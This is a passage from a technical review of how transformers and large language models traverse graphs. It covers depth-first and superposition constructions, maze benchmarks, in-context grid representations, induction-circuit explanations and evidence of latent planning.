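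The traces also differ. Ma and Sojoudi's network writes out every move back, while Saparov and colleagues' network has to skip them all in one forward pass. Skipping them makes the depth-first task harder, but it can't explain the whole difference. In selection-inference, the network is given the node to continue from and only has to name an unvisited child. The forward head does this in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, and the trained networks had difficulty with it on large graphs.

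Finally, the theorem does not say how much training a larger graph needs. It shows that after training for time $t$ with learning rate $\alpha$, the loss is at most

$$C_{N,K}\,(\alpha t)^{-(N-1)/N}$$

where $K$ is the number of dead-end children in the training graph. The loss therefore approaches zero for any fixed $N$. But the theorem doesn't specify how fast the constant $C_{N,K}$ grows with $N$, so training on 50 nodes could take far longer than on 20. Saparov and colleagues measured this kind of practical cost, and only for the training set-ups they tried.

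A useful next experiment would be to train the three-layer network on traces that include backtracking. If larger graphs were still as hard for it as before, the format of the traces would not be the main problem.

### Keeping several branches in one vector

When a model writes a node as a token, it commits to one branch and may have to backtrack. To avoid this, Hao and colleagues proposed chain of continuous thought (Coconut) in 2024, in which the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. That vector can represent several nodes at once.

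Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can use such vectors to search all branches in parallel. The network receives a directed graph, a start and two candidate nodes, and has to say which candidate it can reach from the start. In their construction, the continuous thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

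where $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. They call this mixture a superposition.

Each step works much like one lookup in the depth-first construction, but for many nodes at once:

1. In the first layer, the marker after each edge copies the edge's two nodes.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose start it contains, and adds the nodes where those edges end.
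3. The feed-forward network removes weak traces of other nodes and gives the remaining ones equal weight.

Suppose the six-edge graph also has a node H with an edge to D. H can't be reached from A, so the candidates can be G and H. The table compares the two kinds of search.

| Step | Node written by depth-first search | Nodes in the continuous thought | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 1.00 |
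| 1 | B | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | D | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |
| 3 | B | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 0.38 |
| 4 to 9 | E, B, A, C, F, G | (finished) | |

After three steps, the thought contains G but not H, so the network answers G. The thought also contains the dead ends D and E, but including them took no extra steps. The final thought is enough to choose between the candidates, but it doesn't record that the way to G goes through C, so the network would need more information to write the route.

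Zhu and colleagues' method uses continuous thoughts and needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter. They compare this with the best earlier result for written steps and a fixed number of layers, where the number of steps grows as $n^2$ for $n$ nodes. Nobody had proved that so many written steps were necessary. Ma and Sojoudi's depth-first construction makes the gap look smaller, since a depth-first search follows at most $n - 1$ edges to new nodes and goes back along each at most once, for a total of at most $2(n-1)$ moves. Continuous thoughts can still be much faster on graphs with many short branches.

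### Looking for the superposition

To find out whether training produces such a search, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on problems that take three or four steps. Each stage of training added one more continuous thought before the network had to predict the next node of a correct path. The trained network was nearly perfect, while a two-layer network that wrote its steps as tokens was right about 75% of the time and a 12-layer one 83%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

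This comparison probably makes written steps look worse than they are. The training examples contained only correct paths, without wrong turns or backtracking, so the networks that wrote tokens had to choose the right branch in advance, which depth-first search doesn't require. A fairer comparison would use networks trained on full search traces.

The researchers then measured how strongly each continuous thought attended to different edges. The frontier in the table is the set of nodes that the search has just reached.

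| Where the edge starts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| At any node reached so far | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| On the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the frontier, along the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The network mostly ignores edges it can't use yet, as the construction predicts, but its search increasingly favours the correct path. By step 4, edges on that path get nearly four times as much attention as the average frontier edge. The thought vectors are also more similar to the embeddings of frontier nodes than to those of other reached nodes, and most similar to those of nodes on the correct path.

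The training examples always show the correct path, but at least some of this preference must come from elsewhere. The team trained another network to predict a random frontier node at each stage instead, and it was also nearly perfect and developed a similar preference. The preference may come partly from training on the final answer.

These measurements are good evidence that the thoughts contain several branches, but they are correlational. A more direct test would be to remove one node from a thought and check whether the nodes reachable only through it are missing from the next thought.

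### How one path can teach a network to keep many

It is not obvious why a network trained on a single path per graph would keep the other branches at all. In a follow-up, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a quantity $\mu$, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges that start at nodes it contains. In a simplified network, $\mu$ changes during training in proportion to

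$$d - F(\mu)$$

Here $d$ is the number of edges that lead from nodes already reached to the correct next node. $F(\mu)$ is the average of this number over all nodes, weighted by the probability the network gives each node.

As $\mu$ grows, the network gives more weight to nodes with many incoming edges, so $F(\mu)$ rises. If another node has more incoming edges than the correct one, $F(\mu)$ eventually equals $d$ and $\mu$ stops growing, which keeps the network from putting too much weight on the wrong node. With $\mu$ limited, the network gives reasonable weight to several possible next nodes, and all of them go into the next thought. If the correct node always had the most incoming edges, $\mu$ would keep growing.

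The proof uses linear attention and assumes that the first layer already copies the edges and that the earlier thoughts are correct. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, the researchers measured the difference between the attention scores of frontier edges and other edges. As predicted, this difference rose and then levelled off, after about 125 passes through the training data. After training with two continuous thoughts, the network showed the same pattern in a third and a fourth. Its final accuracy was 96.2%, with the nodes randomly renamed in both training and testing.

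When Zhu and colleagues instead rewarded the network for predicting any reachable node, the difference kept growing. By their argument, this growth should make the network commit too early to nodes with many incoming edges. Yet in the first paper, the network trained on random frontier nodes was nearly perfect and still kept several branches. The two training methods differ, so this result doesn't directly contradict the argument, but it suggests that a limit on $\mu$ is only one way for a network to end up with a superposition.

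## Do large language models find paths in the same way?

The networks described so far are small, and most were trained only on path-finding. Large language models have the same basic design and some of the same parts, such as induction heads, so it is reasonable to look for deduction heads or path merging in them. But the small-model results don't predict what researchers would find.

The main reason is the training data. Saparov and colleagues' networks learned either to search or mostly to guess, depending on how often the training examples required looking far ahead. Outsiders rarely know which graphs a commercial language model was trained on, let alone how much lookahead those graphs required.

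Large language models also differ in how node names are tokenized. In most of the small-model experiments, each node is a single token, which an attention head can match in one step. A large language model's tokenizer may split a coordinate such as (3,4) into several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can look up an edge.

A language model can also write out its reasoning or run a program, so a correct route doesn't show what happens in a forward pass. Studies of the model's internal workings can show that it represents a graph, that the representation affects its answers, or that it searches by following edges towards the goal.

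### Mazes as lists and as character grids

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested four models on mazes from 5×5 to 9×9, with 50 mazes of each size and the start and goal in opposite corners. The mazes came from the maze-dataset library and could contain loops. Each model received a maze as a list of connections or as a grid of characters, with a # for each wall. The researchers asked for the route alone, reasoning and then the route, or the route and then an explanation. The table shows the percentage of routes that exactly matched the reference solution when the prompt included no worked examples.

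| Model | Instructions | List 5×5 | List 7×7 | List 9×9 | Grid 5×5 | Grid 7×7 | Grid 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Route only | 8 | 6 | 2 | 34 | 16 | 10 |
| | Reason first | 86 | 80 | 42 | 34 | 16 | 14 |
| | Explain afterwards | 78 | 72 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | Route only | 32 | 22 | 10 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| | Reason first | 30 | 24 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| | Explain afterwards | 16 | 12 | 6 | 38 | 14 | 10 |
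| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Route only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Reason first | 78 | 60 | 24 | 26 | 8 | 14 |
| | Explain afterwards | 74 | 42 | 24 | 32 | 14 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Route only | 14 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| | Reason first | 74 | 40 | 24 | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| | Explain afterwards | 80 | 44 | 26 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

Three of the four models did far better on lists when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, the most common mistake was to head straight for the goal and ignore the walls. The researchers conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one input format instead of an abstract understanding of the maze.

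Some of the scores may reflect problems with the test itself. An explanation written after the route can't help a model find it, yet asking for one raised Gemini's score on 5×5 mazes given as lists from 8% to 78%. Perhaps the models reasoned first anyway, or the longer instructions led to answers in a format that the scoring recognised. Claude's route-only scores on lists also look more like the result of a formatting problem than a lack of ability. They were 28% for 6×6 mazes and zero for every other size, and they were exactly the same with three or five worked examples.

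Models that score very differently on lists also get oddly similar scores on character grids. The paper's sample grid has no solution, because walls block both ways into the end cell. This may be a careless illustration, but if some test grids had the same fault, no model could have solved them. The gap between formats is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. None of the four models is among the strongest now available.

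The same researchers also fine-tuned T5, an older language model, on 8,000 mazes of a single size. After training on 5×5 mazes, it solved 80.6% of new 5×5 mazes but only 9.3% of 9×9 ones. Training on 9×9 mazes raised the score at that size to 53.7%. Many of the small networks had similar trouble with routes longer than those in training.

### Do the models reuse what they have worked out?

The researchers ran two further tests of whether the models build up knowledge of a maze over several questions. In the first test, each model answered four questions about which of two points was closer to a third, and the fourth question repeated the first. The researchers compared the answers to the repeated question using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.

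On 5×5 mazes, the overlap was 0.85 for Gemini and 0.89 for GPT-5-mini, because both worked the answer out again from scratch. It was 0.40 for Claude, which often referred back to its earlier analysis, and 0.27 for DeepSeek, which mostly gave just the answer. The paper's general conclusion that models treat repeated questions as independent therefore fits only two of the four. Even for those two, repeating a calculation doesn't show that a model lacks an internal map.

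Each question in the second test compared a corner's distance to the centre with its distance to another corner. The distances were measured from the top-left corner in the first question, with the top-right as the other corner; from the bottom-right in the second, with the bottom-left as the other; and from the top-right in the third, with the bottom-left as the other. Overall accuracy ranged from 51.1% to 79.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The written answers rarely reused earlier results, but there was little to reuse because the first two questions didn't ask for either distance needed in the third. The researchers acknowledge that all of their evidence is behavioural and that the models may represent the maze internally without using that representation consistently.

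### Search in writing and search in one pass

When Gemini answers the distance questions, it writes out a breadth-first search, which visits all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on. It does traverse the graph, but it does so in the text it writes. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports similar behavior in models that receive the maze as an image. They convert the image into a text grid and try out paths in writing, which can take thousands of tokens, and they give up when a path is too long for the token limit. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model plans visually.

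Xu and colleagues tested what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps by asking for only the first node on the correct chain of a star graph. After fine-tuning on a single chain length, open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters could look four steps ahead, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o could look five. GPT-5.4 was not available for fine-tuning, so its limit could be higher than the seven steps mentioned earlier.

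On longer chains, most of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers were later nodes on the correct chain. In the earlier star graph, where the chain is 17 → 88 → 31 → 12 → 69, an error of this kind would be answering 31 instead of 88. Backward chaining that stops too early would produce this error. This pattern of errors is the best sign of traversal within a forward pass in these studies of pretrained models, although it comes from behaviour after fine-tuning and doesn't identify the heads responsible.

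Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the steps back from the goal. After only 20 training updates, the models solved graphs that required looking 20 steps ahead.

### A grid of words inside Llama-3.1-8B

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for a graph inside a pretrained model. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4×4 grid and generated a list of words by a random walk, moving from each word to one of its neighbours. Llama-3.1-8B read the list and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. The walk had no destination, so the task didn't require finding a route.

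The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. Once the model had processed enough of the walk, the words formed a recognisable grid. Walks on rings and hexagonal grids gave similar results. When the nodes were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle stayed in the first two directions and the new graph appeared in the third and fourth.

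Park and colleagues measured the match with the Dirichlet energy

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins words $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it. They also proved that vectors which minimise this energy without collapsing to a single point have the graph's spectral embedding as their main directions. This is the node version of the coordinates in Spectral Line Navigation.

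Park and colleagues then tried to move a word to another place on the grid by changing only its position along the first two directions. The model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new place in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the edit. Changing the word's position along three directions raised this to 68%. The study therefore shows that the representation has at least some effect on the model's predictions, though Park and colleagues call the test preliminary. It doesn't show that the model traverses the grid, because every prediction is a single step.

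### A map or a copying rule?

Arditi gives a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so a model can produce a valid next word by using its induction heads to repeat one that followed the current word earlier in the list. These heads depend on heads in earlier layers that copy information from the previous token.

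Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. The table shows the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours late in the walk.

| Heads switched off | Probability of a valid neighbour | Grid still visible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| 4 strongest induction heads | About 0.60 | Not reported |
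| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

Without its main induction heads, the model still does better than guessing, since spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.20. But its accuracy falls by more than half even though the grid remains visible, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions.

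The previous-token heads may also produce the grid. Each time a word appears, they mix some of the preceding word's vector into its own, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. This single step was enough to make a 4×4 grid appear in the plot. But it doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model, where the previous-token heads work from the start. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* by jackransome also replicated the original finding and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

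Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Belief or Circuitry?* that Llama-3.1-8B both copies from its prompt and infers the graph's structure. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two shapes in separate directions of the model's vectors. They then patched the vector at the last position of a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this almost completely switched the predictions from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. It even raised the scores of grid neighbours whose edge to that word never appeared in the ring prompt.

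This last result doesn't rule out copying, as it was meant to, because the inserted vector comes from the grid prompt, where induction heads could already have copied those neighbours. In a better test, the researchers added the average difference between grid and ring vectors to new ring prompts, which moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore has a signal for the type of graph that affects its predictions, but its predictions about edges missing from the prompt were much harder to change in this way.

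Another measurement, a normalised version of the Dirichlet energy, rose slightly as the walk got longer, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better match to the graph should lower it.

Any claim about maps on this task therefore needs evidence that the model does better than it could by copying alone. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the word-grid test on models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, and marks the point at which a model could copy a next word it has already seen.

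### Can a model use the grid for anything else?

If the grid works as a map, a model should be able to use it for other questions. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2-13B. The models continued a walk well when it was already part of their own answer, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to begin a new answer, even though the grid was just as clear in their vectors. Induction heads could explain the difference, because in the second case the last word of the walk is no longer the token immediately before the prediction.

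In another test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. This is harder to do by copying, since the two words are never next to each other in the walk. Accuracy was mostly poor, but it was about 40% on 4×4 grids.

Even that 40% may not come from using the map. The rule gives only eight pairs on a 4×4 grid, and the six in the prompt used 12 of the 16 words. Excluding the new word leaves three, so a model that picked one of them at random would be right a third of the time.

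The models did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning the model contains them but doesn't use them for the new task. By contrast, the taxi network trained on random walks normally uses its map.

Written reasoning only partly helped the four models tested with it (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5). Some did fairly well when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the grid task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so the hard part was working out the layout from the walk.

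### Planning ahead in ordinary text

The clearest internal evidence of planning in pretrained models comes from tasks without a graph. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They extracted features with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. They then traced how these features affect one another.

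One prompt ends with "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate the word "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", but in the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. When the researchers switched such features off, the correct "an" became less likely. When they made the features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely.

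This representation has a causal role, but it involves working backwards only one step, from a planned word to an earlier one. When writing rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models found a rhyme more than half the time but did not choose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which changing a feature for the planned rhyme "rabbit" also changed the words before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also suggests that where planning information forms depends on a model's size and architecture.

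*GraphGhost* (2025) applies circuit tracing to shortest paths, but in a transformer trained on that task. The tracing shows that the network retrieves relevant nodes from the prompt before it chooses the next node. This finding is much less specific than the edge-by-edge climb that Brinkmann and colleagues described.

Qwen-3 8B would be a good model for a closer test, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on star graphs and Hanna and Ameisen had transcoders for the original model. If the transcoders still work after fine-tuning, researchers could check whether features for nodes 12, 31 and 88 activate in successive layers when the goal is node 69, and whether switching off the feature for 31 prevents the model from finding 88.
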